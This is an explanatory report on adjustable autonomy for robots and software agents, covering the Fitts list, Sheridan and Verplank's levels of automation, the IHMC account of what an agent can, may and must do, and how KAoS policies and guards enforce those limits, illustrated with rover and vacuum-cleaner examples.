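# Agent autonomy as the space between what an agent can, may and must do

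## Why researchers wanted autonomy that could be adjusted

Adjustable autonomy is the ability to increase or reduce how much a running system may do without a human. The system may be a robot, a spacecraft or a computer program. An operator who trusts a rover's navigation can let it drive further between check-ins, then shorten the distance when the ground gets rough. The idea grew out of older research on dividing work between people and machines.

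In the early 2000s, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida described an agent's autonomy in terms of the actions it can, may and must perform. This account was unusually exact about what changes when people adjust an agent's autonomy. The researchers also built software that let people change what an agent may and must do without changing its code.

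### Software agents

In the 1990s and 2000s, the term "software agent" meant a program that ran continuously on its own, took in information about its surroundings and acted on those surroundings to pursue a goal. An agent for arranging meetings, for example, would watch several calendars, propose times to other people's agents and rebook when someone fell ill, all without a new command for each step, whereas a payroll program computes the month's wages and stops. Most of these agents ran on hand-written rules and planning algorithms, unlike today's AI agents, which run on language models.

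Researchers never agreed on what separates agents from ordinary programs. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a formal definition of "agent" that would not cover just any program. Others coined new names, such as softbots, knowbots and taskbots, which arguably added to the confusion. Here it is enough to say that an agent acts over a period of time without anyone approving every action. A robot counts as an agent if its control software works this way.

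Space agencies and armed forces had particular reasons to want such agents, and also to want control over them. A radio signal takes roughly three to twenty-two minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so an engineer steering a machine there from Earth would see a boulder too late to avoid it. Remote control was also difficult undersea, where murky water obscured the cameras' view, mechanical arms were clumsy, and delays and noise distorted the link between operator and vehicle. Sending people down was worse, since commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate.

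Leaving the machine to act alone also had dangers. In the 1970s nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied undersea jobs by itself. Even as the technology improved, a mistake could still destroy the vehicle, and the people responsible for a mission could learn something overnight that changed what they wanted from it. Military planners had the same difficulty with software agents. In a coalition operation, agents from several countries might share one network, and no commander could approve every message they exchanged or rewrite an ally's code.

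### Dividing the work in advance

The oldest approach was to divide the work between people and machines at the design stage. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control in which he and nine co-authors asked which functions each should perform. Part of their answer was a list of eleven statements, later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list in full.

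According to the list, people were better than the machines of 1951 at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They were also better at storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive tasks, reasoning deductively, computing, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should give each function to whichever performs it better. In a control tower, the computer would calculate landing times and a person would handle an emergency unlike any before it.

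Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than that rule suggests. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and they were right, since computers now routinely perceive patterns. They also doubted that people could watch automatic equipment for hours and then take over in a crisis, because bored people lose track of the traffic. They preferred to have machines check people, for example by stopping any controller or pilot from putting two aircraft in the same block of airspace. This safeguard would leave the controller free to decide everything else. Adjustable autonomy later reversed these roles, so that people set the limits and machines choose within them.

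Critics have said that the list is outdated and too general, and that it doesn't account for the ways people and machines work together. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a scientific theory that explains which functions end up automated. In their view, it captures the main regularity, which is that people automate a function when the machine does it better. This defence is plausible, but it concerns the long-run pattern of automation and is little help to someone deciding what a machine should do at a given moment. The list gives one answer for each function, but a pilot who is glad to fly by hand in clear weather may want relief ten minutes later. The engineer William Rouse, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, asked why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either the person or the computer could do it acceptably.

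### Ten levels of automation

Research on teleoperators, machines with sensors and arms that a person operates from a distance, divided control between people and computers more finely. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how the two could share control of undersea vehicles. They favoured supervisory control because fully autonomous robots were out of reach. Under supervisory control, a person gives the machine a task, watches its progress and steps in when necessary.

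SUPERMAN, a system that T. L. Brooks was developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same period, illustrates this in practice. An operator could record a short program for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, took a new grip and turned again. If the resistance was lower, the nut was free and control went back to the operator. The operator could take over at any point by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

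Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels for sharing a decision between a person and a computer. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints the condensed version that most later authors use. The table below quotes four of its levels and applies each to an imaginary underwater arm that might close a valve.

| Level | Condensed wording | The arm and the valve |
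|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The computer offers no assistance" | The operator decides to close the valve and moves the arm by hand. |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | The computer proposes closing the valve and waits for a yes. |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The computer announces that it will close the valve in thirty seconds, and does so unless the operator objects. |
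| 10 | "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human" | The computer closes the valve when its program calls for it, whatever the operator thinks. |

At levels 2 to 4 the computer only helps the person choose, offering a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterwards, at level 8 it reports if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to.

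The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of an operator's silence. If the operator has gone for coffee, the arm waits at level 5 but closes the valve at level 6, even though its skills are the same.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems and spoke of a machine's level of autonomy as if it were a single value, a practice the IHMC group came to oppose.

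### Moving the boundary while the system runs

Under supervisory control, the designer still decided beforehand what the machine would do, which suited steady conditions. For varying conditions, researchers began to look for ways to shift tasks during operation. Johnson and colleagues list the names given to this approach: adjustable autonomy, dynamic task allocation, sliding autonomy, flexible autonomy and adaptive automation. In a related approach, mixed-initiative interaction, people and machines work in parallel, and either side can initiate a transfer of work to the other.

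One option is to let a computer decide when the boundary moves. De Winter and Dodou describe a 2008 system by Wu and colleagues that timed a car's messages to its driver. A model of human information processing estimated the driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road, and a controller then calculated how long to wait between messages. De Winter and Dodou doubt that such calculations hold outside the laboratory, where many other things affect a driver. Their doubt applies to any scheme that adjusts a machine using a numerical model of its user. Bradshaw and colleagues instead let people state the limits themselves, in terms that software could enforce.

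### Two senses of autonomy

Talk of giving a machine "more autonomy" conflates two everyday senses of the word, which comes from the Greek for self and law. Johnson and colleagues call these senses self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which something manages without outside help. Their example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a room unassisted. Self-directedness is the degree to which something is free from outside control. Their example is a Mars rover that had little of it because NASA engineers controlled it tightly.

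A machine can be highly self-sufficient but barely self-directed, or the reverse. A computer at level 6 of the scale above is fully self-sufficient for its task because it finds the options, selects an action and carries it out. Yet it starts only when a person asks, and the person can stop it before it acts. Johnson and colleagues conclude that such a machine has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness. That is a little strong, since the computer still picks the action, but it is more self-sufficient than self-directed. The opposite case would be a delivery robot that is free to choose its own routes and hours but needs a passer-by to lift it over every kerb.

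Self-sufficiency also depends on the task. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Urban Challenge, a contest for cars that could drive themselves around a set course. Johnson and colleagues note that a car could be fully autonomous on that course and still be far from able to fetch groceries from the store.

To make the delivery robot more self-sufficient, engineers must give it better wheels or software, which may take months. Someone can make the level 6 computer more self-directed just by removing the veto, which leaves its abilities unchanged. Most research on adjustable autonomy has therefore dealt with self-directedness, the part of autonomy that people can change in the middle of a job.

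### Policies, authorizations and obligations

Programmers can write limits into an agent's own code, but then a programmer has to make every change, and they can't do this for an agent from another organisation. The alternative is a policy, a declared rule held outside the agent's code that permits, forbids, requires or waives a type of action in a given context. People can change a policy without changing the agent, just as a librarian can raise a borrowing limit from five books to ten for the summer without changing how people read.

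Policies are either authorizations or obligations. An authorization permits or forbids an action. On a street where residents may park overnight but lorries may not, residents have a positive authorization and lorry drivers have a negative one. An obligation requires an action or waives a requirement that would otherwise apply. A school that makes pupils sign out before they leave at lunchtime imposes a positive obligation. If it then excuses the oldest pupils, it issues a negative obligation, which differs from a ban because those pupils may still sign out.

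The same kinds of rule can govern an agent. Suppose mission controllers permit a rover to drive up to twenty metres without approval, forbid it to drive on slopes above a certain angle, and require it to send a photograph before it uses its drill. If the first days go well, they can raise the limit to fifty metres. The rover then does more without a human, even though its motors, cameras and navigation software stay the same.

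Bradshaw and colleagues developed their account of autonomy alongside KAoS, a set of software services for writing policies of this sort, checking them for conflicts and enforcing them on running agents. Bradshaw began KAoS at Boeing in the 1990s and continued it at IHMC. Because the services work from outside the agents, they can also govern agents that other teams wrote.

Once people can change the rules this easily, it becomes harder to say whether a change gives the agent more or less autonomy. Raising the rover's driving limit to fifty metres seems to give it more, but the controllers might at the same time require a photograph every five metres, which the rover was previously free not to take. If they permit it to climb a cliff that its wheels cannot manage, the rules change but the rover's behaviour does not.

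## An account of autonomy in terms of possible, permitted and required actions

Bradshaw and colleagues treated the actions that an agent can, may and must perform in a particular situation as three sets. Comparing these sets shows how much choice the agent has.

The "gap" between these sets is shorthand for what the researchers called "wiggle room". An agent has plenty of wiggle room if it can and may do many things but must do few of them, and none if it must do everything it is able and allowed to do.

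### From nested sets to two dimensions

In the 2002 version of the account, the researchers nested the sets, with the required actions innermost. This suits a well-run system, in which nobody orders an agent to do something forbidden or beyond its powers. It works less well for a system with faults, because nested sets cannot partly overlap. Suppose a rover can drive down a slope that its controllers have put off limits, and has permission to climb a cliff that its wheels cannot manage. Neither the set of possible actions nor the set of permitted actions then fits inside the other. Nested sets also leave no place for an order that the rover cannot carry out.

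By 2004 the group had separated the sets along two dimensions. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) puts what an agent can do on a horizontal "descriptive" axis and what it may and must do on a vertical "prescriptive" axis. The descriptive dimension corresponds to self-sufficiency and the prescriptive dimension to self-directedness.

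The regions of the new diagram overlap, so it can show every combination of ability and permission. The researchers could now represent actions that an agent is able but forbidden to perform, permissions it cannot use, and duties it cannot fulfil. They also added a second agent whose abilities partly overlapped with the first one's, which let them show actions that neither agent could perform alone.

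### What an agent can do

The outermost region of the diagram holds the *potential actions*. These are all the actions in the software's ontology, the formal vocabulary of things that a program can represent. They include the actions of every actor the software represents, human or machine. Jung and colleagues include only actions that matter for policy. If the rules concern only where a rover drives, for example, the ontology doesn't need to list each turn of its wheels.

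*Possible actions* are the potential actions that some actor could plausibly perform in the present situation. The researchers count an action as possible if its success is "sufficiently imaginable in the current context", which leaves the boundary a little vague. The set of possible actions also changes with circumstances. For example, photographing the horizon is a potential action every day, but it is not possible during a dust storm.

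*Performable actions* are the possible actions that a particular agent is capable of. Jung and colleagues divide capability into ability, which is the agent's own knowledge and skill, and resources, which are all the other assets it can draw on at the time. A rover with a flat battery still has the ability to drill but lacks the resources. Agents can also be capable jointly, as when two robots carry a long beam by each taking an end.

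### What an agent may and must do

*Permitted actions* are those that current authorizations allow. Authorizations can depend on conditions. For example, driving may be banned only after dark. Some policies come from an authority, such as mission control. Others come from agreements that the actors make voluntarily and that bind them until the agreement ends.

An action can be permitted to an agent even when no one is able to perform it, so the account adds a category, *available actions*, which are both possible and permitted. An available action may still be too hard for the agent. It is *achievable* if the agent can perform it unaided, and *jointly achievable* if the agent and a partner are permitted to perform it together and can do so only by combining their capabilities.

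*Obligated actions* are those that the obligations in force require. A negative obligation removes an action from this set by waiving the requirement. Two or more agents can have a joint obligation only if a policy explicitly names the action as a duty for all of them, and it isn't enough that each is in a position to help.

Achievable actions, which the agent both can and may perform, are *discretionary* if no obligation requires them. These discretionary actions make up the agent's wiggle room.

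The researchers defined these sets in words and diagrams. This report adds the notation in the following table, which describes one agent in one situation. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. ∩ gives the members that two sets share, and \ removes the members of the second set from the first.

| Set | Notation | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | U | Every action on the software's list |
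| Possible | P ⊆ U | Actions that some actor could plausibly perform now |
| Performable | C ⊆ P | Actions within this agent's abilities and resources |
| Permitted | M ⊆ U | Actions that the authorizations in force allow this agent |
| Available | P ∩ M | Actions both possible and permitted |
| Achievable | C ∩ M | Actions both performable and permitted |
| Jointly achievable | C′ ∩ M′ | The same for a pair, where C′ holds what the two can do only together and M′ what the rules let them do together |
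| Obligated | O ⊆ U | Actions that the obligations in force require of this agent |
| Discretionary | (C ∩ M) \ O | Achievable actions that no obligation requires |

Every performable action is possible, so every achievable action is also available. But not every available action is achievable, because an agent may have permission for something that only another agent can do.

### Twelve actions for a rover

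In a hypothetical example, a rover works beside a lander that has a crane, a drill and a laboratory. The software's list contains twelve potential actions. Between them, the two machines can perform actions 1 to 10.

| Action | Possible? | Can the rover do it alone? | May it? | Must it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive down a steep slope | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Drive after dark | Yes | Yes | No | No |
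| 3. Send the day's status report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Photograph a rock | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Drive to a ridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. Scoop up soil | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Measure the wind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8. Load a heavy crate onto the lander | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Drill a deep hole | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 10. Analyse the soil chemically | Yes | No | Yes | No |
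| 11. Send a message through an orbiter that is out of range | No | No | Yes | No |
| 12. Launch a broken scouting drone | No | No | No | No |

In set notation, P = {1, …, 10}, C = {1, …, 7}, M = {3, …, 11} and O = {3, 8}. The available actions are therefore 3 to 10, and the achievable ones are 3 to 7. The rover must send its report (action 3), so its discretionary actions are 4 to 7. It cannot meet its other duty (action 8) alone, because the crate is too heavy.

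If the controllers lift the ban on driving after dark, the rover has five choices instead of four. It was already able to perform action 2, which now becomes discretionary. If the controllers permit it to launch the drone, M also grows by one action, but the rover gains no choices because the drone is broken.

A stronger arm, by contrast, would let the rover load the crate by itself. C would then include action 8, and the rover could fulfil its unmet duty. The discretionary actions would still be 4 to 7, because the rover must load the crate as soon as it can, so the rover would gain capability without gaining any choice.

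Permission to climb an unclimbable cliff works like permission to launch the drone. The controllers could easily miss that it has no effect, since the software would accept it as readily as the night-driving policy.

### Absolute freedom, capability and autonomy

The account has three extreme cases. An agent with *absolute freedom* may perform every possible action and has no obligations (P ⊆ M and O is empty). Absolute freedom concerns only the rules, so an agent could have it and still be able to do very little. If the controllers dropped every prohibition and requirement, the rover would have absolute freedom but still couldn't lift the crate.

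An agent with *absolute capability* can perform every possible action by itself, so C = P. Such an agent could still be under the strictest supervision. In the example above, a rover with its own crane, drill and laboratory would have absolute capability even if its controllers forbade it to move.

*Absolute autonomy* combines the two, so every possible action is achievable and none is obligatory. The discretionary actions are then exactly the possible ones. No practical agent comes close to this, and few people would want one that did. The extremes are mainly useful for showing that an agent can fall short of full autonomy in two unrelated ways, and that removing all the rules addresses only one of them.

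### Duties that an agent cannot fulfil

The researchers also proposed a consistency rule that an agent should be required to perform only actions it is permitted and able to perform (O ⊆ C ∩ M). The rover example breaks this rule because action 8 is in O but not in C.

A requirement can break the rule by demanding an action that is forbidden or one that is impossible, and the two faults need different repairs. If the controllers ordered the rover down the steep slope while the ban on that slope was in force, two policies would contradict each other. Software can find this fault by comparing the policies, and one edit fixes it. The crate is a harder case because its policies are consistent with each other. To find the fault, someone has to know how much the arm can lift, which may have changed if a motor has worn out.

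Jung and colleagues similarly aim to limit permissions to what the agent is likely to be able to achieve. One reason is that abilities change, so a permission that does no immediate harm because the agent can't use it could do harm later. The rover in the example has no drill but is permitted to drill a deep hole. If engineers later fitted it with a drill, it could start drilling at once, under a permission that nobody had thought about when it had no effect.

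The rule about obligations resembles "ought implies can", a principle in moral philosophy that philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. According to the principle, a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. A bystander who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though they may well have a duty to shout for help.

The philosophical principle, however, concerns whether a duty exists at all, whereas the researchers' rule is advice to people who write policies. On a strict reading of "ought implies can", the rover has no duty to load the crate. In the IHMC account, the duty exists because a policy imposes it, and the mismatch between duty and ability is a fault for someone to fix. This seems better for engineering, because controllers could overlook the cases that need their attention if requirements disappeared from the description whenever an agent became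 unable to meet them.

It also keeps the account out of a philosophical dispute. Critics of "ought implies can" point to people who have made themselves unable to meet their obligations. A man who borrows money and gambles it away can't repay it, yet most people would say that he still ought to. A rover might similarly run down its battery on photographs and have too little power left for its report. The researchers don't need to settle whether the rover still has the duty, because their description records both that the policy is in force and that the rover can no longer perform the action.

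Bradshaw and colleagues allowed an exception to their rule: people can deliberately require something that an agent cannot do alone, to make it cooperate. The crate could be an example, because the rover can push it to the lander but needs the crane to lift it. The requirement gives the rover a reason to ask for help.

This exception is smaller than it appears. The requirement makes sense only because the two machines can load the crate together, so the rule has weakened from "can do alone" to "can do alone or with help". An order to launch the broken drone would still be pointless, because the drone couldn't fly even with help. The bystander's duty to shout for help works in much the same way.

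An obligation of this kind still leaves the rover dependent on the lander. If no policy requires the lander to help, it may be busy with its own work when the rover asks, and the rover will then fail in its duty through no fault of its own. A joint obligation prevents this by requiring both machines to act, but it also takes away some of the lander's freedom.

### How duties use up resources

An obligation to perform an action removes the option of not performing it. It can also make other actions impossible, because positive obligations, as Jung and colleagues state, commit an actor's resources and so reduce its overall capability. A rule on the prescriptive dimension can therefore change what an agent is able to do, which belongs to the descriptive dimension.

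Suppose the rover's battery holds 500 watt-hours for the day. The required status report uses 50 and the drive to the ridge would use 400, so the rover can do both. The controllers then require it to measure the wind all day, which uses another 100. The two duties leave 350 watt-hours, which is too little to reach the ridge. The new obligation therefore cuts the rover's discretionary actions from four to two, because measuring the wind is now a duty and driving to the ridge is no longer performable, although nobody forbade it.

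The controllers might not notice this, because they edited a policy about the wind and never mentioned the ridge. A waiver excusing the rover from measuring the wind would restore both options at once.

The battery example also exposes a weakness in the rule of consistency. Suppose the controllers also required the drive. Each of the three duties would be permitted, and the battery could supply any one of them alone. Together they need 550 watt-hours, so the rover is bound to fail in at least one. A check that takes the actions one at a time would miss this, so the software has to consider the duties together and track how much energy each uses.

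When an agent has too few achievable actions, Jung and colleagues list four remedies, which can be combined: remove some environmental constraints so that more actions become possible, grant the agent more permissions, arrange outside help, or relieve the agent of some obligations. Only permissions and obligations are matters of policy. The other two remedies may involve clearing a path or sending a second robot, so changing the rules cannot always give an agent more room to act.

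### Why the researchers rejected a single scale

Jung and colleagues doubted that a theory of adjustable autonomy should even try to explain how to increase or decrease autonomy. They argued that autonomy has several dimensions, and that this counts against mapping "more" and "less" onto a single continuum.

The twelve actions show why. Suppose the controllers allow the rover to drive after dark but also require it to scoop up soil and measure the wind, and that it has enough power for everything. Its discretionary actions change from 4, 5, 6 and 7 to 2, 4 and 5. The rover has lost autonomy by a simple count, but a geologist who has waited months for a night drive might reasonably say that it has gained some. The change would clearly be an increase or a decrease only if one set contained the other, and neither does here. Anyone measuring the sets has to decide what each action is worth, because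 the account assigns no weights.

The same reasoning applies to the rover whose controllers raise its driving limit but require more photographs. The account records the new permission and the new duty separately, without combining them into a total.

Single scales are still popular. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, ranks present-day AI agents on five levels, although it too describes an agent partly by the set of actions it can take in its environment. Levels are practical because a buyer or regulator can remember them and use them to compare two products, which is hard to do with two long lists of actions. But a level leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. Two agents on the same level might have entirely different skills, and the operator can't learn from the level which of them may spend money.

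The researchers also rejected the assumption that more autonomy is better. Jung and colleagues compare an unsophisticated agent with too much freedom to a child alone in city streets at rush hour, a danger to itself and to others. A capable agent under too many constraints never realises its potential. They describe the aim of adjustment as a "sweet spot" between convenience (being able to hand over all of one's work) and comfort (not having to hand over anything that the system can't be trusted with).

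This balance depends on the person as well as the machine. The same researchers note that some skilled drivers prefer a manual gearbox because they enjoy changing gear. Such a driver might still want to do it themselves even if an automatic gearbox did it perfectly.

### The case for setting limits

The best argument for the account is that it separates ability from permission, which the older scales did not do, and so makes failures easier to diagnose. If a rover comes back without a soil sample, it may have been unable to collect one, or a policy may have forbidden it. It may also have spent its energy on other duties, or have been free to collect the sample but done something else. An engineer has to deal with a broken scoop, but a controller can lift a ban or waive a duty within minutes. Knowing that the rover operates at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale would not help anyone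 decide which of them should respond.

Another argument rests on the difference between limits and instructions. An instruction specifies an agent's next action, while a limit rules out some actions and leaves the agent to choose among the rest. The IHMC researchers could draw on remarks about constraints by Thomas Sheridan, who had helped to devise the ten levels. Instructions are often compared to a list of directions, and limits to a map. Someone with directions can reach the station without knowing the town, but is lost as soon as a street is closed. Someone who can read a map can see where the river and the railway block the way and find another route.

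Cognitive work analysis, a method for studying demanding jobs such as air defence and hospital care, developed this idea in detail. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, defines constraints as limits that people must respect if a system is to work well. Within those limits, workers can do their tasks in many orders and use many strategies. Designers who follow this method try to make the limits clear rather than prescribe the right sequence, so that workers can adapt when something unexpected happens or work in the way that suits them.

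The method came out of research on accidents. In the early 1960s Jens Rasmussen's group at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory was studying the reliability of equipment for nuclear reactors. The group found that it could design extremely reliable hardware, but accidents still happened. Rasmussen then analysed 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport. As Naikar reports, human error accounted for about three-quarters of the accidents. The errors arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that the designers had not foreseen and that nobody could have written a procedure for.

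This is good evidence that instructions fail in unforeseen situations, but weaker evidence that limits are enough. Rasmussen's analysis also showed that, in nearly all the cases, the workers, who were trained, could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. A software agent inside well-chosen limits may have neither that information nor the skill to use it. Naikar also notes that researchers have tested the method thoroughly only in the design of displays and controls, and that its other applications lack empirical evaluation.

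Naikar draws a single boundary between possible or acceptable behaviour and impossible or unacceptable behaviour, whereas the IHMC sets of Bradshaw and colleagues have separate boundaries for ability and permission. Separate boundaries are more useful for adjusting a running agent, because a controller can change what is acceptable with a policy but has to work around the limits of what is possible.

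A positive obligation is a kind of instruction, so the account can describe agents directed by limits, by instructions, or by any mixture of the two, which is a point in its favour. If the controllers required a particular action at every moment of the day, the rover would be following a script and would have no freedom to choose what to do. Policies therefore leave an agent flexible only if the people who write them avoid requiring too much.

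Wiggle room also requires more computation. An agent with more options has more to consider before it acts, and the number of possible plans grows quickly. Four options at each of five steps give 4⁵ = 1,024 plans to compare, while seven options give 7⁵ = 16,807. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation and advise using policy judiciously to rule out or require actions in advance where someone else can do so with confidence.

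## How editing policies changes an agent's autonomy while it runs

KAoS, the IHMC group's policy software, let people change, while an agent was working, which actions it was permitted or obligated to take. The group also wanted to adjust what was possible in a situation and what each agent was capable of.

### Four kinds of adjustment

In *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008) list four dimensions of autonomy that software or people can adjust: authorization, obligation, possibility and "performability" (what an agent is capable of). The group's work with robots includes examples of all four.

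Permissions are the easiest to change. In a project for the US Office of Naval Research, one person managed four robots looking for a clear lane for an amphibious landing. Landing craft would need a staging area once the robots had found a lane, so a new policy barred the robots from that area for safety. *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, a 2006 paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, reports that the robots drove around the area on their way back, without any change to their code. An operator could also expand a robot's permissions, letting it identify more objects without help as the operator became more confident in its ability to identify them.

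People add obligations mainly to stay informed or to keep a job going. In a NASA project, an astronaut on a simulated Mars mission told a robot to take a picture. The request failed because the robot was too far away and a policy barred it from moving because of an earlier task. The failure obliged the robot to notify the astronaut and, with the astronaut's consent, to try to pass the job to another robot. The second robot beeped before it drove over because another policy required a warning before any movement. The teamwork came from the policies, since the robots' own programs covered only moving, beeping and taking pictures.

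Obligations can also become a nuisance. The group later required robots to acknowledge requests but waived this requirement under direct remote control, since an operator who can see a robot rolling forward doesn't need a message confirming that it received the command.

Changing what an agent can do requires changing its surroundings. A robot that drives out of radio range can't send its report, even if it has permission. In the Navy project, the network software could restore contact by moving robots to where they could relay the signal. A robot that suddenly left its search might alarm the supervisor or delay the mission, so a policy required the supervisor's approval first. People can also restrict what a robot can do by locking a door, which keeps it out of a room even if its policies are faulty.

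Capabilities belong to the agent and its helpers. If a robot has to watch for movement and its camera fails, it may be able to use sonar instead or hand the duty to another robot. An engineer might also reduce a capability on purpose, for example by removing a rover's drill bit before people work beside it.

Only changes to permissions and obligations are policy edits, but a policy can cause the other two kinds of change. An obligation on one machine can also give another machine more options. The relay robot moves because a policy obliges it to, and once it has moved, the robot that was out of range can report.

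### Policies for a vacuum cleaner

An imaginary robot vacuum cleaner shows how the types of policy work together. Its owner writes these rules:

| Type | Policy |
|---|---|
| Positive authorization | The cleaner may clean any room that the owner has approved. |
| Negative authorization | It may not enter a new room. |
| Positive obligation | When it reaches a new room, it must ask the owner whether to go in. |
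| Negative obligation | While the owner is on holiday, it need not ask. |
| Positive authorization, for one occasion | If the owner has not replied within ten minutes, it may enter that room once. |

At 10:00 the cleaner reaches a newly built study. The ban on new rooms applies, so it stops at the door and asks the owner for approval. If the owner says yes at 10:04, the study joins the approved rooms. If the owner says no, the ban stands. If the owner hasn't answered by 10:10, the one-time permission takes effect, and the cleaner does the study and leaves. It has to ask again the next day.

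Limiting the permission to one occasion is sensible because silence is poor evidence of consent, since the owner may not have seen the request. The ten-minute rule moves the cleaner roughly from level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where it acts only if the owner approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the owner objects in time. The owner can switch between the two levels by adding or deleting one policy, and can limit the change to new rooms.

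The holiday waiver is easier to misread. It excuses the cleaner from asking about new rooms, but the ban on entering them remains, so a cleaner that doesn't ask must skip them. The cleaner may still ask, though, and if the owner has no signal, it may enter the study after ten minutes without a reply. The owner probably didn't intend this, and could prevent it by making the one-time permission apply only when someone is at home.

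### Writing policies and finding conflicts

The owner of such a cleaner wouldn't need to write code. Jung and colleagues describe a graphical tool in which an administrator selects an actor, chooses an action from a list of those that this type of actor can perform, and narrows it with conditions such as a destination or a time. The software stores each policy with a priority number, a time stamp and the place where it applies. An administrator can also add the reason for a policy or a penalty for breaking it.

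The software's vocabulary arranges actors and actions in classes, so a policy can be as general as its author wants. "Robot X must beep before it moves" covers one machine and one sound, while "Robots must warn before they move" covers every robot, including those that join later, and lets each use its own beeper or lights. If the vacuum cleaner's owner wrote the nursery rules for "cleaning machines", they would also apply to a robot mop bought the following year.

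General rules are also more likely to conflict. If one policy lets an agent communicate with everyone in a group and another forbids it to communicate with a particular member, the two conflict over that member. KAoS checked for three kinds of conflict between policies: permitting and forbidding the same action, requiring and waiving it, or requiring and forbidding it. It gave precedence to the policy with the larger priority number and the more recent update. If that didn't resolve the conflict, KAoS prompted the administrator, who could delete a policy, change its priority or have the software narrow it until the two no longer overlapped.

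The cleaner's ban on new rooms conflicts in this way with its one-time permission. The owner could give the permission a higher priority, or rewrite the ban so that it lapses after ten minutes without a reply.

Some combinations of policies are harmful even though the policies don't conflict. Jung and colleagues give the example of one policy that stops the members of a group from communicating with each other and another that stops them from communicating with anyone outside. Together, the two policies prevent the members from communicating with anyone. Similarly, a household could forbid cleaning while anyone is at home, because of the noise, and while the house is empty, because of the fire risk. Each rule is reasonable, but together they prevent any cleaning. In 2004 the researchers hoped that KAoS would eventually warn administrators about such cases.

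### What happens when a robot attempts an action

Each robot carried a guard, a piece of software that stored copies of the relevant policies and checked actions against them. For the vacuum cleaner at the study door, the process would run as follows:

1. The cleaner's control program issues a command to drive into the study.
2. A thin layer of software translates the command into the policy vocabulary, with the cleaner as the actor, entering as the action and the study as the place.
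3. The guard looks for policies in force that cover this action. If it finds none, the command goes through to the motors.
4. Here the guard finds the ban on new rooms, which makes the action unauthorized, and the obligation to ask the owner.
5. The guard blocks the command, and the question goes to the owner. The cleaner can try again after a reply or after ten minutes.

A check can therefore allow an action, refuse it or refer it to a person. If the owner had banned the cleaner from the study outright, with no duty to ask, the check would have ended in refusal. The Navy project's rule about relay robots led to a referral because the move had to wait for the supervisor.

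The guard may also have to check the actions needed to carry out a request, not just the request itself. The astronaut in the NASA project asked for a picture, and no policy forbade pictures, but the request failed because taking that picture required moving, which a policy did forbid. An administrator who bans one basic action can therefore disable many larger tasks that depend on it, including some that nobody had in mind.

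In the 2006 system, a check delayed an action by about ten milliseconds. The robot stored the policies itself, so the guard didn't have to consult a central server each time. Smets, van Diggelen and colleagues (2010) explain in *Assessing Human-Agent Teams for Future Space Missions* that a later version of KAoS did most of the reasoning beforehand. It compiled policies before sending them to the guards, which could then reach decisions almost as fast as looking up an entry in a table.

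An agent could also query the policies before acting. Jung and colleagues describe queries that check whether an action is permitted, list the obligations it would trigger, or return the changes that would make it acceptable. An agent about to message five recipients might learn that it may message only three. Such queries help an agent avoid basing its plans on actions that the guard would refuse.

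Because the guard sits between the control program and the motors, it can stop even a badly written program, whereas an agent that enforces its own limits is only as reliable as its own code. In Smets and colleagues' simulation of crews on Mars, by contrast, agents requested authorization and received an answer, but had to remain able to disobey it. This suited a simulation of how organizations behave, since real crew members sometimes break rules, but it would be unsuitable for keeping a robot out of a landing area.

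A guard can stop only the commands that pass through it. Johnson and colleagues, in the 2006 paper, mention an unmanned aircraft that followed an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. The operators knew the taxiing speed limit, but the aircraft had no information about it. A policy could have blocked the command if someone had written the limit down and connected the guard to the taxiing controls. Johnson and colleagues also accept that policies don't suit low-level control with tight timing, such as keeping a robot balanced. A policy can set the distance a robot should keep from obstacles, while faster software does the steering.

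### Actions that no policy mentions

No administrator can write a policy for every action, so a system needs a default for actions that no policy covers. A permissive default allows these actions, and a restrictive default forbids them. If no two policies conflict, the permitted set M is U \ F under the permissive default and A under the restrictive one, where F is the set of actions that policies forbid and A is the set that they allow.

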